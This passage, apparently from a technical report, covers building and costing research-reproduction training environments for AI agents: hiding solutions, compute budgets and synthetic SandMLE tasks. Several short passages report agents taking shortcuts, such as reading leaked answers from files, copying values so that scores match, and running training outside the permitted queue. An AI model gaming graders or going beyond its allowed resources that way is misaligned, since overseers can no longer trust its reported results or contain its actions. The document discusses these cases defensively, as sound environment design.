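Once the baseline and the published method both work, the builder removes the method's code and anything else that can reveal it, including saved notebook outputs, logs, results tables, trained weights and configuration files. Git keeps deleted files in its history, where an agent can recover them with a single command, so the safest approach is to copy the cleaned files into a new repository with no history. The builder should then run the baseline again, because other parts of the code may have depended on the deleted files. The builder also needs to restrict network access so that the agent can't find copies of the solution online.

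When a task leaks its answer, an agent can get a high score with very little work. Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 of the 45 tasks in the hardest version of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun published code. Agents could read some of the answers from files that existed before the code ran. The benchmark's designers had missed these shortcuts because weaker agents rarely got far enough to find them. Builders should expect similar shortcuts in training tasks and read the logs of successful rollouts, especially after switching to a stronger model.

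Finally, someone who hasn't seen the solution should attempt the task. If a sensible solution scores badly, or the solver has to guess which metric to use, the instructions or the grader need fixing. An agent can make the first attempt cheaply, but a person still has to investigate any failure.

In a small randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with a coding agent and sometimes without. Working without one took about 2.1 times as long, and 5 of the 25 unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit. These were known results, and people often had the authors' code. Finding a method that the builder has removed would normally take much longer.

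### What automated set-up costs

Most systems that set up repositories automatically were designed for ordinary software. *Change2Task* (2026) describes several, including Repo2Run, which writes the instructions for building a container and revises them after errors. An early system in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) recovered correct environments for 20–30% of repositories, at about 30 seconds per attempt. *SetupX* (2026) reports a 92% pass rate for an agent that reuses fixes from earlier repositories. The two tests used different repositories and definitions of success, so the difference between their results is not a reliable measure of progress.

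The checks on these systems have become more demanding. *SWE-rebench* (2025) tested its automatic installation instructions on 18 tasks that people had configured by hand. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) used 103 tasks in ten languages and counted a set-up as successful only if the same tests went from failing to passing as in the manual set-up.

Fu and colleagues give the clearest cost figures. They processed about 572,000 proposed code changes from GitHub on 64 machines and obtained 45,320 working environments for $891,000, or $19.66 each. They spent another $576,000 sampling agents' attempts and removing tasks that were too easy or impossible, which left about 9,000 environments. The total cost was $163 per remaining environment, although the money also paid for about 13,000 rollouts that they used as training examples.

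Reusing an environment across tasks saves a lot of storage. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), the SWE-Gym project needed about 6 terabytes for 2,400 tasks because each task had its own container image. SWE-smith creates tasks by inserting bugs into working repositories, so many tasks can share an image. Its 50,000 tasks need only about 295 gigabytes.

For research code, Wang, Meng and colleagues spent an average of $139.61 per paper on language model use, excluding GPU time and human checking. Each paper contained several experiments, so this comes to about $13 for each of the 387 experiments whose results people had reproduced, though these experiments are less varied than 387 separate papers would be. The language model costs are still small compared with the cost of running the tasks. Eight 24-hour rollouts, each on one GPU, would cost $384 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Salunkhe and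 colleagues assume.

The repaired packages also raised the average success rate across four models from 76.4% to 92.6% and cut spending on model use by about a fifth. Wang, Meng and colleagues calculate that the repairs would pay for themselves after 8 to 13 further attempts at every paper with the three Claude models. The fourth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is much cheaper to run, so one attempt at every paper saves only $66, and it would take about 76 attempts at every paper to pay off the repairs. If the savings were similar in reinforcement learning, one or two groups of eight rollouts per paper would be enough for the Claude models and about ten groups for Gemini.

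### How often agents can reproduce research

The first benchmarks used small tasks or code that was known to run. *CORE-Bench* (2024) has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. *SUPER* (2024) uses research repositories but limits its tasks to ten minutes of computing without a GPU. *AstaBench* now includes SUPER's expert-written tasks and scores them by exact match with an expert's answer.

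Agents have since nearly solved CORE-Bench. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 26.7% on the hardest version, using a scaffold that CORE-Bench's creators wrote. Nadgir and colleagues corrected the faulty tasks and tested GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, where it scored 84.6%. Their best agent, which used Opus 4.6, scored 100%. Part of this rise came from better scaffolds and corrected tasks rather than better models. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench draws on a site whose projects were already reproducible, so it can't show how agents would do on a typical repository.

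Salunkhe and colleagues avoided this bias by grouping papers by what their authors had released. They chose one result from each of 100 papers and gave four agents one attempt each at it.

| Released by the authors | Share of the 687 papers classified | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 13% | 15% |

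The remaining 10% of papers had no experiments to reproduce or needed inaccessible materials. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, including GPU time, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance, so lack of compute was rarely the problem. The agents' most common mistake was to write the method themselves without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

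These rates are probably too low for current frontier agents. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. They also had no human reproductions to compare with, so some of the 76 attempts that ran the right experiment but missed the target may have missed it because of an unlucky random seed.

*ReproBridge* has the opposite bias because it counts only results that people had already reproduced. Its agents succeeded on 68–89% of these using the original code. If the other selected results count as failures, the best model, Opus 5, falls from 89% to 63%. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a much larger effort, a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced only 266 papers (12%) and verified at least one claim in 51%. Missing materials and small-scale tests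 limited what they could establish, and independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

An environment builder can drop papers whose code won't run, but this favours papers with complete releases and modest hardware needs.

### Code without tests

Automated set-up works well for ordinary software largely because unit tests check the result. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), Fu and colleagues include unit tests in every task their system builds, and accept an environment only if the tests fail before the known fix and pass after it. This check shows that the software runs and that the grader can detect a solution.

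The methods for installing packages, reading error messages and reusing containers carry over to research code, but the acceptance rule carries over only if the code has suitable tests. The obvious substitutes for those tests are weak. *EnvBench* (2025) counts missing imports, but in *ResearchEnvBench* the agent with the fewest missing imports was the worst at making the GPU available. A short trial run catches crashes but is weak evidence about the final result. Salunkhe and colleagues found such trials in 62% of successful attempts and 49% of failed ones.

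Builders can still write tests for individual parts. *RepoST* (2025) isolates single functions and installs only the packages they need, so builders can test code from repositories that won't build as a whole. Such a test could catch a data loader that gives every image the same label, but it can't show that a full training run will reach the published score.

To confirm that the code reproduces a paper's result, the builder has to compare the score with repeated runs and check where it came from. In one round of tests on the original code, the main automated auditor in *ReproBridge* rejected 330 of 3,473 scores that matched the paper, for example because the agent had copied a value or measured the wrong thing. In a sample that people also checked, the auditor missed 8 of 39 invalid results. Even a reliable version of this check would take several training runs. It would also help less with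 repairs than unit tests do, because a failed unit test usually points to a particular function, while a baseline that scores two points too low could have a fault almost anywhere.

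## Supplying and costing the compute inside an environment

Every training rollout has to run the research codebase and needs at least one GPU for the models the agent trains. These GPUs are in addition to the ones that generate the agent's own text and update its weights.

Running and training the agent can itself take a large share of the compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that lasted about four weeks on roughly 10,500 Nvidia GPUs. For each GPU that updated weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 generated text. A separate fleet of machines, in more than 20 clusters, ran the sandboxes in which the agent acted. The run produced over 100 million rollouts, or about 4 GPU-minutes per rollout for generating text and updating weights. An eight-hour research rollout with one GPU in its environment would add 480 GPU-minutes. If all 10,500 GPUs did nothing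 but run such environments, 100 million rollouts would take almost nine years, so training on research tasks has to use far fewer rollouts.

### Queues, storage and recovery

A builder can reserve a GPU for each rollout or let many rollouts send jobs to a shared queue. Reserving is simpler, but the GPU sits idle while the agent reads and writes. A queue keeps the GPUs busier but makes agents wait. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that supplies sandboxes for software tasks, notes that a rollout waiting for its sandbox still takes up one of the trainer's places for unfinished rollouts, so slow starts can reduce the number that finish. Waiting for a GPU would have the same effect and could also distort the scores. If the time limit includes time in the queue, an agent that waits two hours will probably score worse than the others in its group, and training will treat its decisions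 as worse.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supplies all this to agents researching post-training, the process of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent requests a training job or an evaluation with a single command. A service outside the agent's sandbox queues the request, assigns GPUs, runs the job and sends back the result. The agent can keep working while the job runs, and the job continues even if the agent's session ends.

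Storage fills quickly because the agents save many checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the 4-billion-parameter model used in *Athanor* takes 8 gigabytes. The agents fully evaluated 174 checkpoints, which total about 1.4 terabytes, and deleting old checkpoints to free disk space was among their most frequent commands.

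Long attempts also have to survive hardware failures. Over four days, the computing platform took back three of the four machines in use. The system had logged each request before acting on it and kept the agents' files, transcripts and saved models on separate storage, so each agent could resume on a new machine in 11 to 69 minutes. The agents lost 23 GPU-hours of unfinished work and some files stored only on the machines' own disks.

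Three interruptions in 416 machine-hours is a small sample, but at that rate about 4 in every 64 eight-hour rollouts would lose their machine. Restarting them from the beginning would waste only about 15 GPU-hours, since interruptions come halfway through on average. The delay matters more, because a rollout that fails in its seventh hour and starts again holds up the rest of its group for six to seven hours.

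The cluster can also interrupt the GPU training job. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system that runs rollouts separately from that job and can pause and resume them when this happens. Pausing a research rollout is harder than pausing a coding one because the system must also save the GPU's memory or go back to the last checkpoint.

### What two research campaigns used

Zhou and colleagues tested Athanor with a team of four agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent had a machine with eight GPUs, and they could read each other's notes and reuse each other's models. The agents' goal was to raise a small Qwen model's average score on six kinds of task, including maths, code and logic puzzles. They raised it from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours. The official version, post-trained by Qwen's developers, scored 66.5, and the difference is within the margin of error.

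The agents' jobs occupied GPUs for 3,086 hours. Zhou and colleagues price these at $3.49 an hour, the median on-demand rate across 41 cloud providers in October 2026, which gives about $10,800. The agents' inference cost another $1,074, or about 9% of the total of roughly $11,800. Someone renting the machines for the whole period would pay an extra $800 for idle GPU time.

Training used 54% of the available GPU-hours, evaluation 22%, and generating text for the models to learn from 17%. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and less than 4% reasoning. They usually ran several experiments at once, so GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. A cheaper or faster agent would therefore barely have reduced the bill, unless it had also chosen better experiments.

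These are the costs of running agents that Anthropic had already trained, and the campaign did not update Claude's weights. In reinforcement learning, the whole four-day campaign would count as one rollout, and a group of eight rollouts would cost about $94,000 before any update to the weights.

An earlier project used a similar amount of compute over a much longer period. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent redesign an image classifier on a shared cluster. The agent submitted about 150 jobs over ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. That would cost around $8,400 at the same rate, though some of the cluster's GPUs were older. A typical run took two and a half hours, and the longest took about six days. Training and waiting in the queue took up roughly 90% of the ten weeks.

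The agent ran one experiment at a time so that it could attribute each result to a single change. It ended its turn after submitting a job, and a script woke it when the job finished. The agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones, so Safdar and Saadeldin simplified the queue's status messages. The agent also tried to train models on the computer meant only for logging in, so they blocked training outside the queue. During active periods, they spent an hour or two a day watching for failures.

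*Athanor* used about 30% more GPU-hours but finished in a sixteenth of the time by running 32 GPUs in parallel. Parallel hardware can shorten the wait for a rollout without lowering its cost.

### The cost of one pass over a set of tasks

The GPU cost of using a task once in training is

number of rollouts × hours per rollout × GPUs per rollout × price per GPU-hour

Running 64 eight-hour rollouts, each on one GPU at $3.49 an hour, costs 64 × 8 × $3.49, or about $1,790. At 64 rollouts per task, one pass over 1,000 tasks costs about $1.8 million. These figures exclude the agent's own tokens and any time the GPUs sit idle during updates.

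| Rollouts | Hours each | GPUs each | GPU-hours per task | Cost per task | Cost for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 512 | $1,790 | $1.8 million |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 64 | $223 | $223,000 |
| 64 | 2/3 | 1 | 43 | $149 | $149,000 |
| 64 | 24 | 1 | 1,536 | $5,360 | $5.4 million |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 4,096 | $14,300 | $14.3 million |

The third row uses the 40-minute limit of the Shakespeare task. Prices vary, but at the $2 per GPU-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed, the first row would cost $1,020 per task. A laboratory that owns its GPUs may pay less than the rental price, but it still gives up other uses of those GPUs.

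Reducing the group from 64 rollouts to 8 cuts the cost per group by a factor of eight, but a smaller share of the groups are usable. At a 5% pass rate, about 96% of groups of 64 are usable, compared with roughly a third of groups of eight, so the cost per usable group falls only from about $1,860 to $660. A usable group of eight also usually has only one success to learn from.

Adding GPUs to each rollout doesn't have to raise the cost in proportion. If eight GPUs finish the same experiments in an eighth of the time one would take, the GPU-hours stay the same. The cost goes up if the agent uses the extra capacity for larger experiments, or if the work doesn't split efficiently across GPUs.

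Training also needs many environments at once. In its software experiments, *SWE-MiniSandbox* used batches of 16 tasks with eight rollouts each, so each update needed 128 environments. If these were eight-hour research tasks with one GPU each, an update would use 1,024 GPU-hours and cost about $3,570. A hundred updates would cost $357,000 and take at least 33 days with 128 GPUs. With 32 GPUs, the rollouts would run in four shifts, so training would take over four months but use the same number of GPU-hours.

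### Environments that don't need a GPU

Research tasks are expensive partly because the agent's actions need the same scarce hardware that runs the agent. Computer-use training, which teaches an agent to use ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, can also involve long attempts, but its environments are much cheaper to run.

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers. Its tasks used office programs, browsers and 94 imitation websites, none of which needs a GPU. Many rollouts could share one copy of an imitation website because the site kept each rollout's data separate and could reset it on request.

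The training runs used 23,040 and 61,440 GPU-hours for the agents' own models. If each of the 2,000 virtual machines had also needed a GPU, the environments would have cost about $7,000 an hour and used 23,000 GPU-hours in less than half a day.

*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a smaller system in which 70 servers without GPUs could host 1,120 desktops. The agent was served and trained on 32 GPUs, or one GPU per 35 desktops. The system allocated the desktops twice as many processors in total as the servers had, which works because a desktop needs little processing while the agent decides where to click. A GPU busy training a model has no such spare capacity.

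Desktops still take a lot of ordinary hardware at scale. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough to run tens of thousands of environments at once. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), running thousands of desktops was a bigger bottleneck than running the model. However, the servers are cheaper and easier to find than GPUs, and the work is easier to recover after a failure. The ProCUA-SFT system saved each rollout's record after every step, so a machine crash lost at most one unfinished rollout. For research tasks, saving a record of the steps is not enough, because a crash would still destroy the half-trained model.

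### Fixed budgets

Most builders control costs by giving each rollout a fixed budget. With a time limit, a rollout's maximum cost is the limit multiplied by the number of GPUs and the hourly price per GPU. Zhou and colleagues describe two examples. PostTrainBench gives an agent one GPU for ten hours to improve a small model on one benchmark, so an attempt uses at most $35 of GPU time at Zhou and colleagues' price. RSIGym instead gives each run a budget for services such as training and evaluation, and records what the agent spends.

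The type of limit affects what the agent can try. Karpathy's five-minute limit on each experiment makes results easy to compare, but the agent can't carry unused minutes over to a longer run. A total budget in GPU-hours lets the agent choose between many short experiments and a few long ones, so it has to learn to plan how to use the hours.

A limit on submissions controls the cost of scoring. The agents in *Athanor* requested 255 full evaluations, at roughly $10 each. A limit of 20 would have kept the total to about $200 and reduced the chance of selecting a model because of a lucky score. When the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best models, 19 had first scores higher than the average of their later ones. But an agent with fewer evaluations has less information about what to try next.

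Fixed budgets rule out some kinds of research. Three of the four agents in *Athanor* began with fine-tuning runs that used 51 to 68 GPU-hours. An agent with one GPU and an eight-hour limit would run out of time long before it had a first model to study. A smaller dataset would shorten the run but might change the result.

Discoveries that depend on earlier results are also out of reach in an eight-hour task. Ten hours into the campaign, one agent noticed that its fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as the evaluator required on five of the six tasks. Reinforcement learning didn't fix this at first because the training answers included some random word choices and rarely got stuck. The agent switched a quarter of the training answers to the evaluator's rule and rebuilt the set of training problems. The model's score rose from 49.7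 to 57.3, and the other three agents copied the change.

Short budgets also favour large, early gains. The best score in *Athanor* reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the first change the agent kept provided 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points it gained on the first dataset. That change added a standard component that the starting design lacked. Training on short tasks would give agents plenty of practice at finding such omissions but little at making progress after the obvious improvements have been made.

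Some findings also change with scale. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent gained 0.68 points on the first dataset by turning off methods that blend training images together. On a harder dataset, with a model about four times as large, turning one of them back on in a mild form gained 0.77 points. Two other settings also reversed. The dataset, the model and parts of the test procedure changed together, so it isn't clear which was responsible. Still, an agent that only worked on the smaller problem would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger one. Checking at full scale takes a lot of compute even when people do the research. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't run the full-length test of their final design because it would have taken another week of GPU time to check a gain of 0.26 points.

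A builder could reduce the compute that some of this research needs by starting the task partway through. For example, an agent could receive the fine-tuned model that scored 49.7, along with its answers, and have to improve the model. The agent in *Athanor* used about 22 GPU-hours for each round of reinforcement learning on that model, so a round would fit within eight hours on three GPUs. The new agent would practice diagnosing the model's faults, but not deciding whether that model was worth more GPU time.

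## Shrinking experiments so that they finish in seconds

A builder can also make every experiment in a rollout smaller. Training on 150 examples instead of millions takes seconds, so agents can attempt many more tasks on the same GPUs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta built the most developed system of this kind, SandMLE, for the comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning described earlier. SandMLE starts from 60 MLE-bench competitions, called seed tasks, and generates new tasks with tiny synthetic datasets.

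### Why a real dataset can't simply be cut

If the agent got only 150 examples from a real competition, almost every rollout would miss every medal, because the medal thresholds come from people who trained on all the data. Most groups would then produce no update.

A builder could fix the scoring by training a few baselines on the reduced data to set new thresholds, but the task itself might no longer make sense. In one of the seed competitions, the goal is to identify the species of animal in a photograph, with 23 classes of very unequal size. A random sample of 150 photographs would average six or seven per class and could easily have none from the rarest, in which case no method could learn to recognise that class. SandMLE avoids this by inventing data for which a small sample should be enough.

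### How SandMLE builds a task

Language models fill four roles. The first, the Data Strategist, describes the structure of a seed dataset without mentioning its subject, for example "images, 23 classes, a few of them dominant". It then picks a new industry that could produce data with that structure, chooses ways to make the problem harder, and writes a specification for 50 to 200 examples.

The specification includes a hidden rule that generates the labels:

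label = f(z) + ε

Here, z stands for measurable features of an example, f is a formula and ε is noise. Pictures of damaged roads taken from a moving vehicle replaced the animal photographs. The features include the share of pixels that lie on an edge, and the noise is motion blur. The agent gets the images and the training labels, but not the formula.

The MLE Developer writes a Python script that generates the data. For the road task, the script draws 147 images of road surface with cracks and potholes, blurring each frame more than the last. The script also sets median, bronze, silver and gold score thresholds, which replace the human leaderboard. In one example from the prompt, the median threshold is based on a majority-class guess, bronze on linear regression and silver on a random forest, while gold is near the best score that the noise allows.

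The MLOps Engineer writes the grader and runs it on a submission of random predictions. The Technical Writer then writes the agent's instructions. If the data script or the grader crashes, the model that wrote it gets the error message and tries again.

A final check compares the thresholds. If a higher score is better, a task passes only if

gold > silver > bronze > median, and gold > the dummy submission's score

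The signs are reversed for metrics where lower is better. Of 1,200 planned tasks, 1,119 had working data and 1,106 also had a working grader. The threshold check removed another 194, leaving 848 tasks for training and 64 for validation.

This check catches tasks whose scoring is plainly wrong, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach gold. A task would also pass even if a dummy submission beat the median threshold. Small test sets add to the problem. The prompt specifies a test set about a fifth the size of the training set, so a task with 150 examples has about 25 for testing, and each test example counts for four percentage points of accuracy.

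The tasks can still distinguish strong models from weak ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran four models on 64 of them and compared the models in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 93% of its comparisons, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four, won 26%.

### Partial credit for milestones

The agent earns part of the reward at each of several milestones:

| Milestone | Reward added | Running total |
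|---|---|---|
| Correct formatting at every step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Valid submission | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Median threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bronze threshold | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Silver threshold | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gold threshold | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained with groups of four rollouts. Suppose all four are correctly formatted. One never produces a submission, one produces a valid submission below the median, one reaches bronze and one reaches silver. They score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives advantages of −1.40, −0.41, +0.58 and +1.24. If the reward counted only formatting and gold medals, all four would score 0.1 and the task would add nothing to the update.

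To test the milestones, the researchers trained the same three models with a reward of 0.1 for formatting and 0.9 for gold. On the 22 test competitions, those models won 3, 4 and 3 medals, the same as before training. With the milestone reward they won 5, 5 and 6. The largest model also beat the median human entrant on 8 competitions instead of 4, but the middle-sized model did so on 6 instead of 7. The experiment removed the credit for a valid submission and all three lower thresholds together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

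### How much time it saves

Using code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers measured an average execution time of 196.17 seconds on the seed tasks and 14.31 seconds on the synthetic ones. For 64 rollouts with 20 executions each, the totals are

64 × 20 × 196.17 seconds ≈ 69.8 hours

64 × 20 × 14.31 seconds ≈ 5.1 hours

At the $3.49 per GPU-hour used earlier, that is $243 for the seed tasks and $18 for the synthetic ones. The training run had 100 updates. If each used 16 tasks with four rollouts per task, the run needed 6,400 rollouts. At 20 executions per rollout, these would have taken about 7,000 hours of execution on the seed tasks or about 510 on the synthetic ones.

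The seed tasks averaged 4.09 million examples, roughly 30,000 times as many as a typical synthetic task, but the synthetic tasks ran only 14 times faster. Much of the remaining 14 seconds is probably fixed overhead, such as starting Python and loading libraries, so cutting the data further would save little time. Generating the agent's text also takes as long as before.

### What the results show

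The researchers tested the models on 22 real competitions from MLE-bench Lite, the easier portion of MLE-bench. They trained the models in ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and running code. They also tested the two larger models in AIDE and AIRA, which search through many versions of a program.

| Model size (parameters) | Scaffold | Medals before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
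|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | ReAct | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 14 billion | AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 14 billion | AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 billion | ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 billion | AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 billion | AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The smallest model's medal rate rose from 13.6% to 22.7%, a relative gain of two-thirds, but this was an increase from three medals to five. Even if the model kept all three of its earlier medals, two gains and no losses would happen a quarter of the time if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Better evidence is that the medal count rose in six of the seven comparisons and never fell, although all seven use the same 22 competitions and only three trained models.

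The 30-billion-parameter model gained no medals in AIDE, and it beat the median on 4 competitions both before and after training. AIDE may already provide some of the persistence and error-fixing that the model learned in ReAct. The model gained two medals in AIRA, so the benefit of training depends on the scaffold.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also tested the two larger models on 62 competitions from Qiang and colleagues' *MLE-Dojo*. They scored each submission by the percentage of human entrants it beat, then averaged the scores across competitions. In the benchmark's own scaffold, the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 29.1 to 38.6 and the 14-billion-parameter model from 9.6 to 12.6. In AIDE, the gains were smaller, from 26.0 to 28.7 and from 37.7 to 37.9.

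Most of this improvement seems to come from agents making valid submissions more often. If invalid submissions count as zero, dividing each score by the share of valid submissions gives the average score of the valid ones. That average rose only for the larger model in the benchmark's own scaffold, from 41 to 46. It fell in the other three comparisons, from 44 to 37, 35 to 31 and 51 to 50. The newly valid submissions may have been for harder competitions, which would lower the average without any loss of skill. The results are still much better evidence that the agents learned to produce valid submissions than that they learned to build better models.

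### What an agent can learn from 150 examples

Debugging should transfer well, because a misspelt column name or a missing import causes the same error with 150 examples as with four million. The same goes for much of pipeline design, which includes loading the data, choosing features, fitting a model and writing predictions in the right format.

It is less certain that tasks this small teach an agent to validate its models. Models overfit easily with so few examples, so the agent has good reason to practise checks such as cross-validation, which tests a model on several splits of the training data. But SandMLE gives the agent a tool that scores its submission, along with a prompt to keep refining until the score is satisfactory. An agent that can see its test score doesn't need a validation set, and the best of several scores on 25 examples is partly luck. A builder could avoid both problems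 by withholding the test score until the rollout ends.

Synthetic data could also teach habits that don't carry over to real data. In the road task, a script calculated the label from the number of edge pixels, so an agent may do best by guessing that rule, but labels for real photographs don't come from a short formula.

Agents get no practice at skills that only matter in large runs, such as working out how results change as the model and dataset grow, dividing training across many GPUs, or responding when the loss suddenly jumps two days into a run. SandMLE also limits each execution to 90 seconds. When a rollout exceeds that limit, SandMLE leaves it out of the update, so the agent gets neither credit nor penalty for starting something too slow.

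The agent learns to keep working for longer than it did in training. Training rollouts had at most 20 turns, but the largest model's medal rate on the real competitions kept rising as the turn limit increased to 30. At higher limits, the rate fell because the history no longer fitted in the model's context window and the agent began repeating itself.

### Whether small-scale findings hold at larger scale

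If the best method changes with scale, an agent trained on small experiments may learn to prefer methods that fail in large ones. Several recent studies have compared how methods rank at different scales, but none started with as few as 150 examples.

The evidence is most encouraging for choices about training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes using small image classifiers to predict how changes in the training data would affect a large one. On ImageNet, classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller predicted these effects almost as well as the large one itself, with a correlation of 0.19 instead of 0.21. Both correlations are low, partly because of randomness in training.

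Language models give similar results, but close rankings can change. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven recipes for selecting fine-tuning data on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two sizes is 0.82. The top two recipes swapped places, though they were only 0.02 points apart on the larger model, and the third fell to fifth. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 collections of pretraining data and models from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It reports that the compute needed for a reliable choice varies greatly by benchmark, and that eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes did no better than ranking the data at one size with the same compute.

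According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), dataset rankings from small models transfer much better to larger models if the small models train with a very low learning rate, so each update changes the weights only slightly.

Optimiser results transfer less well from small experiments to large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives trained 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Some pairs of optimisers also swapped rank during a run as the learning rate fell, so stopping early could lead to the wrong choice. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that one family of optimisers beat AdamW on small models with large batches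 but lost this advantage on bigger models.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, reports that small runs can predict the results of larger ones if the training method is stable. But methods differ in the performance they eventually reach, so a builder who compares them only early in training could choose one that learns quickly and then stops improving.

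The improvements that agents find in small experiments have a mixed record on larger ones. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model and found 20 improvements. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that together they cut the training time of a larger, though still small, model by 11%. The combined figure doesn't show how many of the 20 helped. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, one of the settings whose effect reversed on the larger problem was drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training. Removing it improved the result by 0.46 points on the first dataset and worsened it by 0.60 on the second. When the problem changed, the agent kept its old settings until a person told it to tune them again.

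*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge et al., 2026) tested what happens when training lasts longer. Its agents improved a small language model using ten-minute training runs, with goals such as reaching a set quality in less time. The researchers then ran six of the resulting training programs for an hour. After 30 minutes, each had achieved a quality that the original program needed considerably more time, data or updates to reach. Four stayed ahead for 42 to 51 minutes, but by the end of the hour the original was ahead of all six.

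The learning-rate schedules explain at least part of this reversal. In two of the programs, the rate had fallen to its minimum by about 27 minutes, so training made little progress after that. The underlying ideas transferred better to longer runs. An agent that used one-hour runs to combine and adapt ideas from all the searches reached 0.911 bits per byte, compared with 0.930 for the original program at the same model size.

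A larger jump in scale was less successful. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. On models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, their best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and the strong model's full potential, compared with 23% for two human researchers. It gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, although Anthropic tried only one idea and used a simple measurement. Methods that agents had developed to reduce faults such as deception had better results. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

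Small experiments are therefore useful for discarding weak ideas, but less reliable for choosing between ideas that perform similarly or for setting a learning-rate schedule. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small models alone can never establish whether a result transfers to larger ones, so researchers must check with larger runs.

An environment could build in this check by letting the agent run small experiments and then scoring its final choice in a longer run. For 64 rollouts, a one-hour final run each would add 64 GPU-hours to the 5 spent on small experiments, cancelling almost all of the saving. A ten-minute run each would add about 11, bringing the total to 16 GPU-hours instead of 70. If someone has already recorded results at several scales, the grader could look up the answer without a new run.

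## Answering from recorded experiment results

If someone has already run an experiment, an environment can return the stored result without running it again. The builder of a lookup-table environment trains a model once for every combination in a grid of settings and stores the scores. The agent proposes a combination and gets its score within seconds, without a GPU. The recorded experiments can be any size, so this approach can cover the large training runs that small synthetic datasets leave out.

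### Tables from architecture search

Researchers first built such tables for neural architecture search, in which an algorithm looks for a good arrangement of a network's layers. Some searches took months of computing, and results were hard to compare because groups used different training procedures. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) therefore trained every network in one deliberately small family for *NAS-Bench-101*. Each network repeats a block with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation, which allows about 423,000 distinct designs. They trained each design on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 passes over the data. Training these five million models took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

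A query returns one of the three runs at random, so a search algorithm faces the same noise as in live training. The table also records how long each run took, and a search ends when the recorded times of its queries add up to a set limit. Ying and colleagues used the table to run each of several search algorithms 500 times. With live training, this would have taken over 900 TPU-years, about nine times as much as building the table took.

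They also tried two reinforcement learning methods. A small neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation tended to settle quickly on a poor design, but a simpler method, which directly adjusted the probability of each connection and operation, beat random search. Both methods were trained within a single table, and neither had to transfer to a new problem.

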